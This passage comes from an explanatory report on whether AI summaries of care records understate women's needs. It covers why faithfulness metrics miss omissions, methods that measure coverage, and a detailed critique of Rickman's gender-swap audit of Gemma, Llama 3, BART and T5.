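The researchers chose summaries that had changed the framing drastically, for example from negative to positive. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), an earlier version of the same research, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found such reversals in only 1.4% to 2.2% of Amazon review summaries. Milder softening was more common in news interviews, where 8.9% to 13.1% of summaries went from negative to neutral. The shoppers didn't see this milder kind of change, which is closer to what happens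 in summary B.

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether seeing the source material corrects the impression a summary leaves. They showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary and a set of customer reviews. About half the participants saw the summaries first. The researchers had edited each summary by hand into a positive and a negative version that covered the same features.

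Participants' attitudes moved an average of 0.64 points towards the summary on a five-point scale. Summaries had more influence when they came first, but reviews had a similar influence in either position and could override a first impression. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more.

Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. The published coefficients imply that a positive summary shown first raised attitudes by about 0.3 points, while a negative one lowered them by about 1.5. Attitudes may have had more room to fall than rise because people had just read a seller's description. Still, a reassuring care summary might sway a reader less than an alarming one.

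Summaries can also influence opinions on public issues. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), people who saw an AI summary in their search results expressed attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance than people who saw none.

### Would an in-person assessment correct the summary?

None of these experiments isolated the effect of mild understatement like that in summary B. The clinical notes used hostile wording, the shopping experiments used strongly positive or negative summaries, and the MedPerturb summaries lost facts as well as changing the wording. No published experiment appears to have tested how care staff allocate support after reading language model summaries, although one may exist. Rickman's London study compared the wording of summaries about men and women but did not compare the decisions that followed.

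In a simple test, care managers could read either summary A or summary B, chosen at random, and say how many hours of home care they would offer Mrs Ellis. They could then watch a recorded assessment and answer again, which would show how much of any difference between the two groups remained.

A real assessment would probably correct some of it. A social worker who watched Mrs Ellis try to dress would see that "needs help" meant "unable". Her weight loss and the pain that wakes her at night are harder to see and might come up only if someone asked. Summary B mentions falls, which could prompt a question about injuries, but nothing in it would prompt one about weight. The shoppers who changed their minds had been shown the reviews, but a social worker would have to know what to look for.

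An assessment also comes too late to correct the decision about whether and when to hold it. If staff use summaries to decide who is seen first, an understatement in Mrs Ellis's summary could make her wait longer before anyone has a chance to notice it.

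## Why do faithfulness metrics miss a one-sided understatement?

An in-person assessment may come too late to correct a summary, so it would help to catch the understatement before anyone reads the summary. Developers already run automatic checks on summaries, and many of these measure faithfulness. Summary B of Mrs Ellis's care note should pass every faithfulness check, because the note supports every statement in it. A model that writes summaries like A for men and like B for women should also pass.

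### How the metrics work

Most faithfulness metrics break the summary into sentences or smaller claims, check each one against the source, and combine the results into something like this:

faithfulness = supported claims in the summary ÷ all claims in the summary

Faithfulness metrics measure precision, the share of a summary's claims that the source supports. Coverage is the corresponding recall, the share of the source's content that the summary includes. Faithfulness metrics differ mainly in how they decide whether the source supports a claim.

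Entailment classifiers are models trained to recognise when one text must be true if another is. They divide up the summary rather than the source, as *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) explains. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced an early one, FactCC, in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They made training examples by automatically altering sentences from source documents. The alterations that counted as errors were adding a negation and swapping a name, pronoun or number, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). None of these makes a fact vaguer or leaves it out. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) notes that simulating every type of error this way is hard.

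Later classifiers are more accurate, but they ask the same question:

- SummaC splits both texts into sentences, scores pairs of them for entailment and combines the scores. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, reported a balanced accuracy of 74.4% across six datasets, where guessing would give 50%.
- AlignScore learns from several tasks at once, including entailment and question answering, according to Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*.
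- MiniCheck is a small model trained on realistic errors that GPT-4 wrote. *MiniCheck* (2024) reports that it matches GPT-4's accuracy at a four-hundredth of the cost.

Other metrics use question answering. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020) had a program write questions about the summary, answer each one from both the summary and the source, and compare the answers. In *QAFactEval*, Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested different components for each step and improved on earlier metrics of this kind by an average of 14%. For summary B, the program might write the question "What does Mrs Ellis need help with?" The answer from both texts is "washing and dressing", so the summary passes. The program would not write a question about her weight, because the summary doesn't mention it.

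Other metrics split the summary into atomic facts, each stating one thing, and look for evidence for each. This is stricter about sentences that mix true and false details, but the facts still come from the summary.

An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score or compare texts. It could in principle look for anything, including omissions, but what it looks for depends largely on the prompt. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested a judge already in commercial use whose instructions included the line "omissions are NOT errors".

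### Why vagueness costs nothing

Entailment runs in one direction. Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, writes F(T) for the set of facts that a text T expresses. A text T₁ then entails T₂ when

F(T₂) ⊆ F(T₁)

T₁ already contains everything in T₂. For example, "A person in an orange shirt reaching up" entails "A person is ...", even though the second omits the shirt.

A summary that leaves out a fact makes fewer claims, and the source still entails all of them. The source also entails a more general version of any fact it states. If Mrs Ellis "is unable to wash or dress without help", then she also "needs help with washing and dressing". The reverse doesn't hold, since many people who need help could manage without it on a good day. If the note had said "needs help" and the summary "unable", a good classifier should mark the summary as unsupported.

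Faithfulness metrics can therefore catch exaggeration but not understatement, which could make a group comparison misleading. If model Q from the earlier example produced its gap by understating the woman's facts and exaggerating the man's, a faithfulness metric would flag only the man's summary, and an evaluator might conclude that the model's summaries were better for women.

The same asymmetry leads developers who select models on faithfulness alone to favor vague ones. A summary that reads only "Mrs Ellis is 84" gets a perfect score, and each further detail is another chance to make a mistake.

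Here is an invented example. A record contains six facts, and a model summarises it once as Mr Ellis's and once as Mrs Ellis's.

> Mr Ellis is unable to wash or dress without help. He fell twice in March and broke his wrist. He has lost 6 kg since January, and hip pain wakes him most nights.

> Mrs Ellis needs help with washing and dressing. Her daughter visits every Sunday.

| Fact in the record | Mr Ellis's summary | Mrs Ellis's summary |
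|---|---|---|
| Unable to wash or dress without help | kept | softened |
| Fell twice in March | kept | missing |
| Broke a wrist | kept | missing |
| Lost 6 kg since January | kept | missing |
| Hip pain on most nights | kept | missing |
| Daughter visits every Sunday | missing | kept |
| **Faithfulness** | 5/5 = 1.0 | 2/2 = 1.0 |
| **Coverage** | 5/6 | 2/6 |

Both summaries are perfectly faithful, and only coverage separates them. Counting the softened fact as missing would lower the 2/6 to 1/6.

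### Near-perfect faithfulness with half the concepts missing

Real summaries show the same pattern. *CliniCIRCA* (Zhang, Ishfaq and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to summarise 52 hospital discharge notes for patients with at least one psychiatric diagnosis. The model turned each note into a timeline of events, human reviewers corrected the timeline with clinicians' guidance, and the model then wrote a summary from it. An LLM judge rated 99.93% of the summaries' claims as faithful, and all 52 summaries got the top score.

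The researchers also counted medical concepts, such as diagnoses and drugs, that appeared in both the source and the summary. Precision was 0.725 but recall was 0.519, so the summaries left out roughly half of the source's concepts while cutting the word count by only about a third. As the researchers point out, the judge scored only the claims that a summary made, so it could not detect these omissions. It was also instructed not to penalise them.

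A recall of 0.519 doesn't mean that half the important facts were missing, because the prompt told the model to exclude lab results, vital signs, examination findings, allergies and most past medical history. Much of that is sensible in a short summary, but the exclusions also covered descriptions of the patient's affect (visible mood). The researchers acknowledge that the summaries therefore don't always report changes in mood. In psychiatry, such changes are evidence of need, and a metric that checks only what the summary includes cannot detect their omission.

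Omissions are also common in clinical use. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-generated chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. It also cites an evaluation of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, in which 47% of summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

### What coverage metrics add

A coverage metric starts from the source, so it can detect a missing fact. *QuestEval* (2021) does this with question answering. It scores relevance as well as consistency, and its answering model can return "unanswerable" when a summary lacks the answer.

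The difficulty is deciding which facts belong in the summary. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) used an LLM judge to score summaries from a cancer care app. Completeness averaged 0.860, compared with 0.944 for faithfulness and 0.992 for factual accuracy, and some summaries scored zero on completeness. When the researchers read the low-scoring summaries, they found that the judge had marked them down mainly for not repeating the patient's name after the first sentence, which hardly matters.

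Other methods estimate importance more carefully. MED-OMIT, a metric for summaries of medical conversations, weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis. That suits a doctor trying to identify an illness, but it could give little weight to whether someone can dress themselves, because this rarely changes a diagnosis, even though it matters a great deal for home care.

Lin and colleagues instead learned importance from what clinicians had written. They took 5,000 hospital admissions with 2.9 million sentences of notes and labelled each sentence by how the clinician's own summary treated it:

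| Label | Meaning | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The summary makes no claim that the sentence supports | 63.5% |
| 1 | The sentence supports a claim but adds a value, time or method that the summary doesn't state | 30.5% |
| 2 | The summary states the same fact | 5.9% |

A model trained on these labels picks the 100 sentences in a new record that a clinician is most likely to cover. An LLM judge then checks each one against the AI-written summary and flags those with label 0 as possible omissions.

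In a blinded review of 25 summaries, two clinicians looked at the ten highest-ranked flags for each. At least one clinician agreed with 56% of the flags, and both agreed with 28%. A pipeline that used a language model to judge importance did worse, at 33% and 7%. Learning from clinicians helped, although the two reviewers often disagreed about what counted as an important omission. It is unknown how many omissions the method missed, because nobody read the full records to find them.

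Label 1 is the bigger problem for understatement. Suppose the record states "She fell twice in March" and the summary refers to "recent falls". The record's sentence supports the summary's claim and adds a number and a date, so it gets label 1 and isn't flagged. A summary could soften every fact this way and still have no flagged omissions.

A model that learns from past summaries which sentences are important could also reproduce old bias. If clinicians had left women's pain out of their summaries more often than men's, the model might learn to rank sentences about women's pain lower. It would then be less likely to flag the omission when a language model also left women's pain out.

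### LLM judges rarely notice what is missing

A simpler method is to ask an LLM judge whether anything important is missing. Fox and colleagues tested this with 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair contained a clean note and a copy with one error, either an omission or added or altered content. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note lower than the clean one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance level.

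Eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. Asking about completeness helped a little, as did asking eight times and combining the answers. But when the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none could reliably identify the notes with omissions without also flagging many clean ones. Deleting "omissions are NOT errors" from the commercial judge's prompt did not help.

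According to the researchers, judges often miss omissions because an omission leaves no text to point at. They got better results by first listing the facts in the consultation transcript, then asking whether each one was in the note. This raised the score for omissions to 0.786 on a held-out set of pairs, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the best ordinary judge. Giving an ordinary judge the same kind of list but still asking for one overall score produced only about a third of the improvement.

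Averaging the answers can also hide an omission, because one missing fact among about 38 changes the average very little. Average coverage was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for notes with an omission. A rule that flagged any note missing a critical fact caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, with false alarms on 2.1% of clean notes. At the same false alarm rate, a threshold on average coverage caught 7.6%.

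The best method caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, at a false alarm rate of 6.2%. It used a single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check them, and it let the model reason at length. It caught 53% of omissions when the fact was completely missing, but only 28% when part of it remained elsewhere in the note. A softened fact resembles the second case, since "recent falls" keeps part of "fell twice in March and broke her wrist".

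Fox is affiliated with Composo, a company that uses LLM judges commercially. The errors in the notes were artificial. The basic result held with a judge from another model family.

### Changing the source instead of searching the summary

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes a method for testing whether a summary's wording depends on a particular fact in the source. The method does not use a judge.

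One fact in the care note is that Mrs Ellis has lost 6 kg. The evaluator gives a language model the note followed by summary A, and records the probability the model assigns to each word of the summary. The evaluator then changes "6 kg" in the note to "2 kg" and scores the same summary again. Summary A should become less probable because it mentions 6 kg, while the same change should barely affect the probability of summary B, which doesn't mention weight.

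For a summary S with T tokens (words or parts of words) and a source X, the average log-probability is

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, earlier tokens of S)

The dependence on the fact is the drop when an altered source X′ replaces X:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

A small Δ suggests that the summary omits the fact. Averaging Δ over two or three different alterations makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

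The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair contained a chosen fact, and the other had it removed or made vaguer. They report AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen summary without the fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one with it. Random scoring would give 0.5.

| Test | AUROC across four models |
|---|---|
| Several alterations of the fact, averaged | 0.764 to 0.825 |
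| One alteration | 0.713 to 0.779 |
| Alterations that belonged to other examples | 0.533 to 0.553 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.493 to 0.527 |
| One alteration, minus the effect of a harmless paraphrase | 0.591 to 0.624 |

The best text-only method the researchers tried, an entailment classifier that checked whether the summary supported the fact, scored 0.640. Its near-chance results on unrelated changes show that it responds to the chosen fact. But it also responds to the fact's exact wording, and most of its advantage disappeared once the researchers subtracted the effect of paraphrasing the source. It might therefore score a summary that rewords a fact as if the summary had left the fact out.

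This method can sometimes detect when a summary softens a claim. It distinguished "nearly three quarters" from "a large share", although an entailment check of the summary against the source would accept the softer phrase. It failed to distinguish "two years" from "several years". These are single examples. In addition, 12 of the 80 pairs had construction faults, although removing those pairs made little difference to the results.

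The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, but the model that scores a summary doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. A council could score a vendor's summaries with an open-weight model on its own computers, though it would still have to choose the facts to test. The experiment also used only 3,500 characters of each source, and care records can cover decades.

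### Stress tests of metrics and human labels

Faithfulness metrics are less stable than their accuracy figures suggest, even for the errors they are meant to catch. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit summaries of science fiction stories, legal judgments and computer science papers in seven ways that should preserve their accuracy. These included paraphrasing, replacing words with synonyms and turning statements into equivalent negations. They then scored the summaries before and after the edits with six metrics, including AlignScore, MiniCheck and two versions of SummaC.

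No metric gave consistent scores throughout. MiniCheck's scores changed little overall but were less consistent for the equivalent negations, especially in legal text. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when the researchers paraphrased summaries of legal judgments. In a swap audit, a difference between the woman's and man's faithfulness scores could therefore come from phrasing that doesn't affect accuracy.

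One of the seven edits shortened the summary further. The study treats any change in score after this edit as a weakness in the metric, which is fair if the metric is only meant to check whether the remaining statements are true. But by that standard, an ideal faithfulness metric would give the same score after someone cut half of Mrs Ellis's needs from her summary.

Comparing the overall similarity of source and summary doesn't solve the problem. Many programs measure this similarity with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Adeola used an embedding model to compare each original passage with an accurate rewrite and with a near-copy that had one fact changed. The near-copy scored as more similar to the original in 99.58% of 8,327 cases.

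Developers usually test faithfulness metrics against human labels, which have their own problem. In theory, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined whether human annotators apply this rule. They had five language models judge every sentence of the summaries in four widely used benchmarks, then compared taking the lowest score for each summary, as the rule requires, with taking the average.

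On two benchmarks, the human labels matched the average more closely for all five models, and on the other two, they did so for three of the five. The researchers also checked a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and 61 contained real errors. It seems people often accept a summary when most of it is right.

This matters when softening makes a statement false. If one sentence of a ten-sentence summary wrongly said that Mrs Ellis "washes and dresses independently", the summary could still be labelled "faithful" because the other nine were accurate. A metric that agreed with such labels would score higher on the benchmark than one that detected the error.

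### Comparing coverage between groups

The evidence suggests that it would be more useful to check each version's summary against the same list of facts and compare which facts are kept for each group. One list works for both summaries because the two records in a counterfactual pair contain the same facts.

The facts should come from the source alone, before anyone sees a summary. Each then gets a type, such as mobility, pain, self-care or family support, and a weight for how much it bears on the person's need. A checker marks it in each summary as kept (1), softened (0.5) or missing (0). The half mark is an arbitrary choice, but it prevents "needs help" from counting the same as "unable". For each type of fact:

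coverage = sum of (weight × mark) ÷ sum of weights

The group gap in coverage is then the average difference over all the pairs.

In the Ellis example, suppose the facts about self-care and weight loss have a weight of 3 each, and those about the two falls, the broken wrist and the hip pain have a weight of 2 each. The weights of these five facts about need add up to 12. Mr Ellis's summary keeps all five facts and scores 12/12. Mrs Ellis's keeps half of one fact weighted 3 and scores 1.5/12, or about 0.13. For family support, his summary scores 0 and hers scores 1.

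Separating the types of fact matters because two summaries can have the same total but include different types. If Mr Ellis's summary had mentioned only his weight loss and hip pain, both summaries would have had a simple coverage of 2/6, even though his would have contained two needs and hers contained one softened need and a reassuring fact about her daughter.

The weights are the weakest part of the method. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details without a rubric, the models agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two other models reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. But when a physician blindly re-graded ten facts that the system had called critical, the physician agreed on only one, and on six after seeing more context. All ten were clinically relevant. For social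 care, the people who make decisions about support should probably set the weights. They should not see the person's gender when they do, and evaluators should check whether the gap remains under other reasonable weights.

It would also help to report how often each group's summaries omit at least one critical fact, since a serious omission may barely change the average.

A checker that makes many mistakes can still be useful here. Suppose it wrongly marks a share m of missing facts as kept, and a share f of kept facts as missing. If these rates are the same for both groups, then (ignoring softened facts and weights)

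measured gap = true gap × (1 − m − f)

With m = 0.3 and f = 0.1, a true gap of 10 percentage points would appear as 6. The checker's mistakes make the gap look smaller, and they can create a false gap only if the checker treats women's and men's summaries differently. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral ones before the check removes the most obvious cause of different treatment.

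## What happened when the same care records were summarised as a man's and as a woman's?

Rickman's London study is a swap audit of real care records. Four models summarised the same person's records, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and the study compared the summaries' tone, topics and words. It did not check each summary against a list of facts. Google's Gemma mentioned men's health problems more often and described women's needs less directly. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference.

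### How the pairs were made

The records came from one London local authority, where social workers wrote them between 2010 and 2020. Rickman used one part of each record, a "pen portrait" of the person's needs at the time of an assessment. Turning these portraits into counterfactual pairs took five steps:

1. Rickman started with records for 3,046 older adults and kept the 2,030 portraits that had at least 200 words.
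2. Rickman removed duplicates, portraits of more than 500 words (which exceeded the computer's memory), and portraits that would not describe a comparable situation with the gender changed. Those included any that mentioned domestic violence or a mastectomy.
3. Llama 3 copied out each remaining portrait. The prompt asked for an exact copy, but the model also corrected spelling and punctuation.
4. Llama 3 rewrote the clean copy with the other gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "older lady" became "older gentleman".
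5. A program counted the sentences and the words in each sentence, ignoring gendered words such as "man". Rickman discarded any pair whose counts differed.

This left 617 pairs, 361 of them originally about women and 256 about men. The average age was 82.5, and 69% of the people were recorded as white British. The exclusions make the comparison cleaner, but they remove the records in which gender most affects someone's needs.

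If a rewrite replaced one word with another, such as "frail" with "weak", the word counts would still match. Rickman also reports that every term used in the topic analysis appeared equally often in both versions, which is some further evidence that they matched.

### How many summaries?

BART (from Meta) and T5 (from Google) date from 2019 and served as benchmarks. The two newer models, Gemma and Llama 3, came out in 2024 and had 7 billion and 8 billion parameters respectively. Each model summarised every text six times, with maximum lengths of 50, 75, 100, 150 and 300 tokens and then with no set maximum. The total is

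617 records × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

That makes 14,808 pairs, or 3,702 for each model. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025), gives 29,616 pairs, twice the real number. Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025) and Winson's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers* repeat the mistake.

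Even 14,808 is too high a count of the independent evidence, because all the pairs come from 617 records and six summaries of one record have a lot in common. In the appendices to Rickman's working paper, the average sentiment scores for BART's summaries are identical with a 300-token limit and with no limit, so BART probably produced the same summaries both times.

### Tone

Rickman first used two sentiment scorers, programs that rate how positive or negative a text is. SiEBERT labels each sentence positive (1) or negative (0). Regard, which researchers designed to detect demographic bias, gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. Rickman averaged the sentence scores for each summary and fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

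sentiment = model + gender + (model × gender) + maximum length + record + error

The model × gender term allows each model to have its own gender gap. The record term accounts for the fact that some people's circumstances sound worse than others', whatever their gender. The table shows the women's average minus the men's, so a positive number means the women's summaries sounded more positive.

| Model | Gap on Regard | p | Gap on SiEBERT | p |
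|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | −0.0036 | 0.051 | 0.0094 | 0.031 |
| T5 | −0.0049 | 0.007 | −0.0100 | 0.019 |
| Gemma | 0.0069 | <0.001 | 0.0420 | <0.001 |
| Llama 3 | −0.0021 | 0.25 | −0.0055 | 0.20 |

SiEBERT classified about four more sentences in every hundred as positive when Gemma's summary was about a woman. The gender gap in Gemma's Regard scores was less than one hundredth of the scale. Summary length mattered more than gender. Removing a 50-token limit raised the Regard score by 0.045 and lowered the SiEBERT score by 0.084.

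Those two changes go in opposite directions, and the correlation between the scorers was only 0.09, so they have little in common. It is somewhat reassuring that both still showed a gap for Gemma, but neither was trained on care records, so the scores can't show whether the women's needs looked less serious.

The scorers' own bias doesn't explain the gap. On the source texts, both scorers rated the male versions higher by less than 0.0006, and neither difference was significant. The third scorer, which Rickman dropped, rated the male source texts 0.0071 lower than the matching female ones. That is about the size of Gemma's gap on Regard, so an evaluator who used this scorer without checking it could have found a similar gap in a model that had none.

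Rickman also tested whether the results depended on a few unusual records by drawing 1,000 new samples from the original set and repeating the analysis on each. Gemma's gap was significant at the 5% level in 962 samples on Regard and in all 1,000 on SiEBERT. Llama 3's was significant in 32 and 40 respectively, slightly fewer than the 50 expected by chance. Rickman treats the results for BART and T5 as borderline. Their gaps were significant in 331 to 651 samples, and two of the alternative statistical models found no significant gap for either.

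### Topics

To investigate the difference in tone, Rickman counted terms on four topics. He used Llama 3 and Gemma to find relevant phrases in the original portraits, then edited the lists by hand. The last two columns show how many more or fewer terms the men's summaries contained than the women's.

| Topic | Gemma, women | Gemma, men | Gemma, difference for men | Llama 3, difference for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
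| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | +4.7% | −0.6% |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | +8.1% | −0.6% |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | +9.9% | −0.5% |
| Subjective language | 22,143 | 22,153 | 0.0% | −1.3% |

Gemma's first three differences are statistically significant but small. The men's summaries contained one extra physical health term for every five or six summaries, and one extra mental health term for every fourteen.

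The counts may understate how much the summaries differ in detail. The physical health list in Rickman's appendix includes "care needs", so a sentence as vague as "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs" counts as a mention of physical health, just as a reference to a fracture does.

The list of subjective terms has a similar problem because it includes "needs", which Gemma used 3,656 times for women and 3,209 times for men. Without that word, the men's summaries would contain about 2.5% more subjective terms than the women's. Rickman writes that Gemma used more subjective language for men, but the published totals are almost equal.

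The significance tests are also less reliable than they look. Rickman used a chi-squared test, which treats every counted word as an independent observation, but if one summary of a record mentions dementia, the other five probably do too. If this quadrupled the variance of the counts, the physical health difference would no longer be significant at the 5% level. For the mental health difference, a factor of less than three would be enough.

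However, the pairing has the opposite effect. Two versions of one record share most of their content, so their counts should differ less by chance than those of unrelated texts. The published totals don't show which effect is larger. Resampling whole records, as Rickman did for sentiment, would show whether the topic differences are larger than expected by chance.

### Words

Rickman then compared the frequency of individual words, which meant thousands of tests. To limit false positives, a word had to differ significantly both in its total count and in a regression that adjusted for the record and the maximum length. For Gemma, 34 words passed, compared with 21 for BART, two for T5 and none for Llama 3. These are some of Gemma's:

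| Word | Women | Men | Uses per 100 women's summaries | Uses per 100 men's summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | 5,042 | 2,726 | 136.2 | 73.6 | 85% more for women |
| describe | 3,295 | 1,764 | 89.0 | 47.6 | 87% more for women |
| despite | 753 | 478 | 20.3 | 12.9 | 58% more for women |
| needs | 3,656 | 3,209 | 98.8 | 86.7 | 14% more for women |
| able | 689 | 848 | 18.6 | 22.9 | 23% more for men |
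| unable | 276 | 373 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 35% more for men |
| complex | 105 | 167 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 59% more for men |

The most common difference was that Gemma more often began a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes", while a man's began with the man himself. At least nine of the 22 words that were more common for women, including "highlight", "mention" and "discuss", come from such phrases, so they are better read as one finding.

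"Unable" and "complex" were much rarer. The 35% difference for "unable" amounts to fewer than three extra uses per 100 summaries. "Able" was also more common for men, and "unable" made up a similar share of all uses of the two words in men's summaries (31%) and women's (29%). Gemma seems to have made more direct statements about both what men could do and what they couldn't. It used the vaguer noun "ability" 45% more often in women's summaries.

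Rickman illustrates the softer language Gemma used for women with "she requires assistance", which appears in a paired example where the man is "unable to meet his needs at home". But "require" was 23% more common in the men's summaries, so that wording isn't typical of the women's.

The most lopsided result is for "disabled", which Gemma used 18 times for men and once for women. Since Gemma summarised each record six times, those 18 uses could come from only a few people. BART, by contrast, used the word 18 times for women and never for men.

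Openings that describe the text may also explain part of the difference in topics, because in a summary limited to 50 tokens, a phrase such as "The text describes Mrs Smith's current situation" leaves less room for her illnesses. If that were the main cause, the gap should be largest at the shortest maximum lengths. Rickman tested whether the gender difference in sentiment varied with maximum length and found no significant evidence that it did. That counts against the explanation, but the test combined all four models and did not cover topics. Counting health terms only in the summaries with no maximum length would be a more direct test.

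The cause matters to anyone trying to fix the model, because an instruction to describe the person directly might be enough. It matters less to a care manager, who doesn't see the missing illnesses whatever the cause.

### Paired examples

The word counts don't show how different two summaries of one record could be. These extracts are from three of Rickman's examples of Gemma's output:

| Summary about a man | Summary about a woman |
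|---|---|
| "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility" | "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care" |
| "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" | "subsequent health complications" |
| "a serious fall and fractured bone in his neck" | "current situation and her healthcare needs" |

In the second and third pairs, general phrases replace specific illnesses and injuries, as "long-term health conditions" did in summary B of Mrs Ellis's care note. The first pair is more worrying because the woman's summary gives a reason to think she needs no help. The man's summary says he has no care package, which could mean that he copes alone or that he has gone without help he needs. Without the original record, readers can't tell which summary describes the person better.

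Rickman chose these examples to illustrate the pattern and doesn't report how many pairs differed this much. A few of the examples are less clear. For example, Gemma called a man "a disabled individual" and the matching woman "a wheelchair user", which is arguably more informative.

The older models sometimes made women's needs look greater. T5 wrote "He is fine" about a man and "She was dishevelled" when the same person was described as a woman. BART added a sentence to one woman's summary saying that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". It used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, but the difference was not significant. A test of average word counts cannot detect a single sentence like the one BART added, but Rickman points out that even one could affect how a care professional treats someone.

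### Did Gemma leave out women's illnesses or invent men's?

If a man's summary mentions an illness and the matching woman's doesn't, the model may have omitted it from hers or made it up for his. Rickman checked this by searching every summary and original portrait for 54 medical terms. The 29,616 summaries gave the models 1,599,264 opportunities to mention a condition that was not in the source. The four models did so 18 times in total, 11 times for women and seven for men.

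Counting 54 chances for error in each summary makes the error rate look smaller than it is, since no 50-token summary could name 54 conditions. But even per summary, the rate was only about one in 1,600. Gemma's summaries for men contained 674 more physical health terms and 272 more mental health terms than its summaries for women. Seven invented conditions could not account for that difference, so it almost certainly came from diagnoses left out of the women's summaries.

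The check doesn't cover words like "complex" and "disabled", or statements about how well someone copes. If only the man's summary calls the medical history complex, Gemma may have exaggerated his needs by adding a word that wasn't in the portrait, or understated the woman's by leaving out one that was. Rickman concludes that Gemma downplayed women's needs, and the evidence supports this for diagnoses. For the rest of the language, the study shows a gap between the men's and women's summaries, but not how much each group's summaries shifted in severity from the portraits.

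### How strong is the result for Llama 3?

Llama 3's non-significant results could mean that there was no difference or that the study was too small to find one. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval for its gap of about −0.006 to 0.001 on Regard and −0.014 to 0.003 on SiEBERT. Both intervals exclude a gap as large as Gemma's. Llama 3's topic counts for men and women were also within about 1% of each other. Its summaries could still differ in ways that these measures miss, and Rickman acknowledges that the strict tests on individual words may have missed some real differences.

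A bigger concern is that Llama 3 prepared the texts it later summarised. It copied out every record and then wrote the gender-swapped version. A model might treat two texts more consistently when it wrote both, which could make Llama 3 look fairer than it would be on social workers' original notes. Rickman doesn't mention this when discussing the study's limitations.

Llama 3 may have made the men's versions sound more serious, but this is a weaker objection to the result for Gemma. If it had, the other models should have tended to write more serious summaries about men too. T5's summaries of men were slightly more positive than its summaries of women, and BART's results depended on the scorer. Gemma may still have responded to some small difference that didn't affect the other models.

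The gaps could also come from chance variation between runs, which Rickman did not measure. Rickman replies that each version had six summaries and that several measures gave consistent results. The Llama 3 result also supports Rickman's case, since the same procedure did not find gaps for every model.

Rickman also repeated the analysis on about 400 synthetic case notes written by language models. Gemma again mentioned physical and mental health significantly more for men and used "text" and "describe" more for women. Llama 3 again showed no significant difference. Rickman (2024) published the code and synthetic notes in *samrickman/evaluate-llm-gender-bias-ltc* so that other researchers can run the analysis without the confidential care records.

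This makes it unlikely that Gemma's result was a fluke of the London records. But "assistance" appeared more often for men in the synthetic results, which is another reason to doubt that "requires assistance" is typically used for women. The article doesn't name the models that wrote the synthetic notes or swapped their genders, so the repeat can't settle the question about Llama 3's wording.

Rickman cites mixed evidence from other studies. In one, Llama 3 also did better than Gemma on tests that changed only gender. Another found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

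### From short portraits to care decisions

All the texts were between 200 and 500 words long, far shorter than a full care record. Rickman says the length was limited because the records had to stay in a secure environment with modest hardware, and because longer texts are more likely to mention something that makes a gender swap implausible. Rickman sees no compelling reason to expect a model's gendered language to change just because the input is longer.

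That may be right about individual words, but it is less convincing about omissions. A social worker had already chosen what to include in each pen portrait, so the models were condensing something short. A model that summarises twenty years of notes has to leave out far more, so it has more chances to treat women and men differently, though the differences might average out over a long record. We can't tell from the study which would happen.

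The study also did not measure whether anyone would make a different decision after reading the summaries. Rickman argues that care managers use records to decide how quickly to act, and that a man with a "complex medical history" may seem to need more help than a woman "living alone in a town house". In the working paper, Rickman adds that summaries will probably be most useful to people who don't know the case, such as a manager allocating work or a social worker taking over. Rickman expects an in-person assessment to correct some first impressions but thinks it would be "optimistic" to rely on it to correct all of them.

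The Rickman lay summary says that Gemma's wording could make men appear to need more support than women in identical situations. This fits the evidence well because it describes a difference in how needs appear and doesn't claim that any woman received less care.

### How other reports changed the findings

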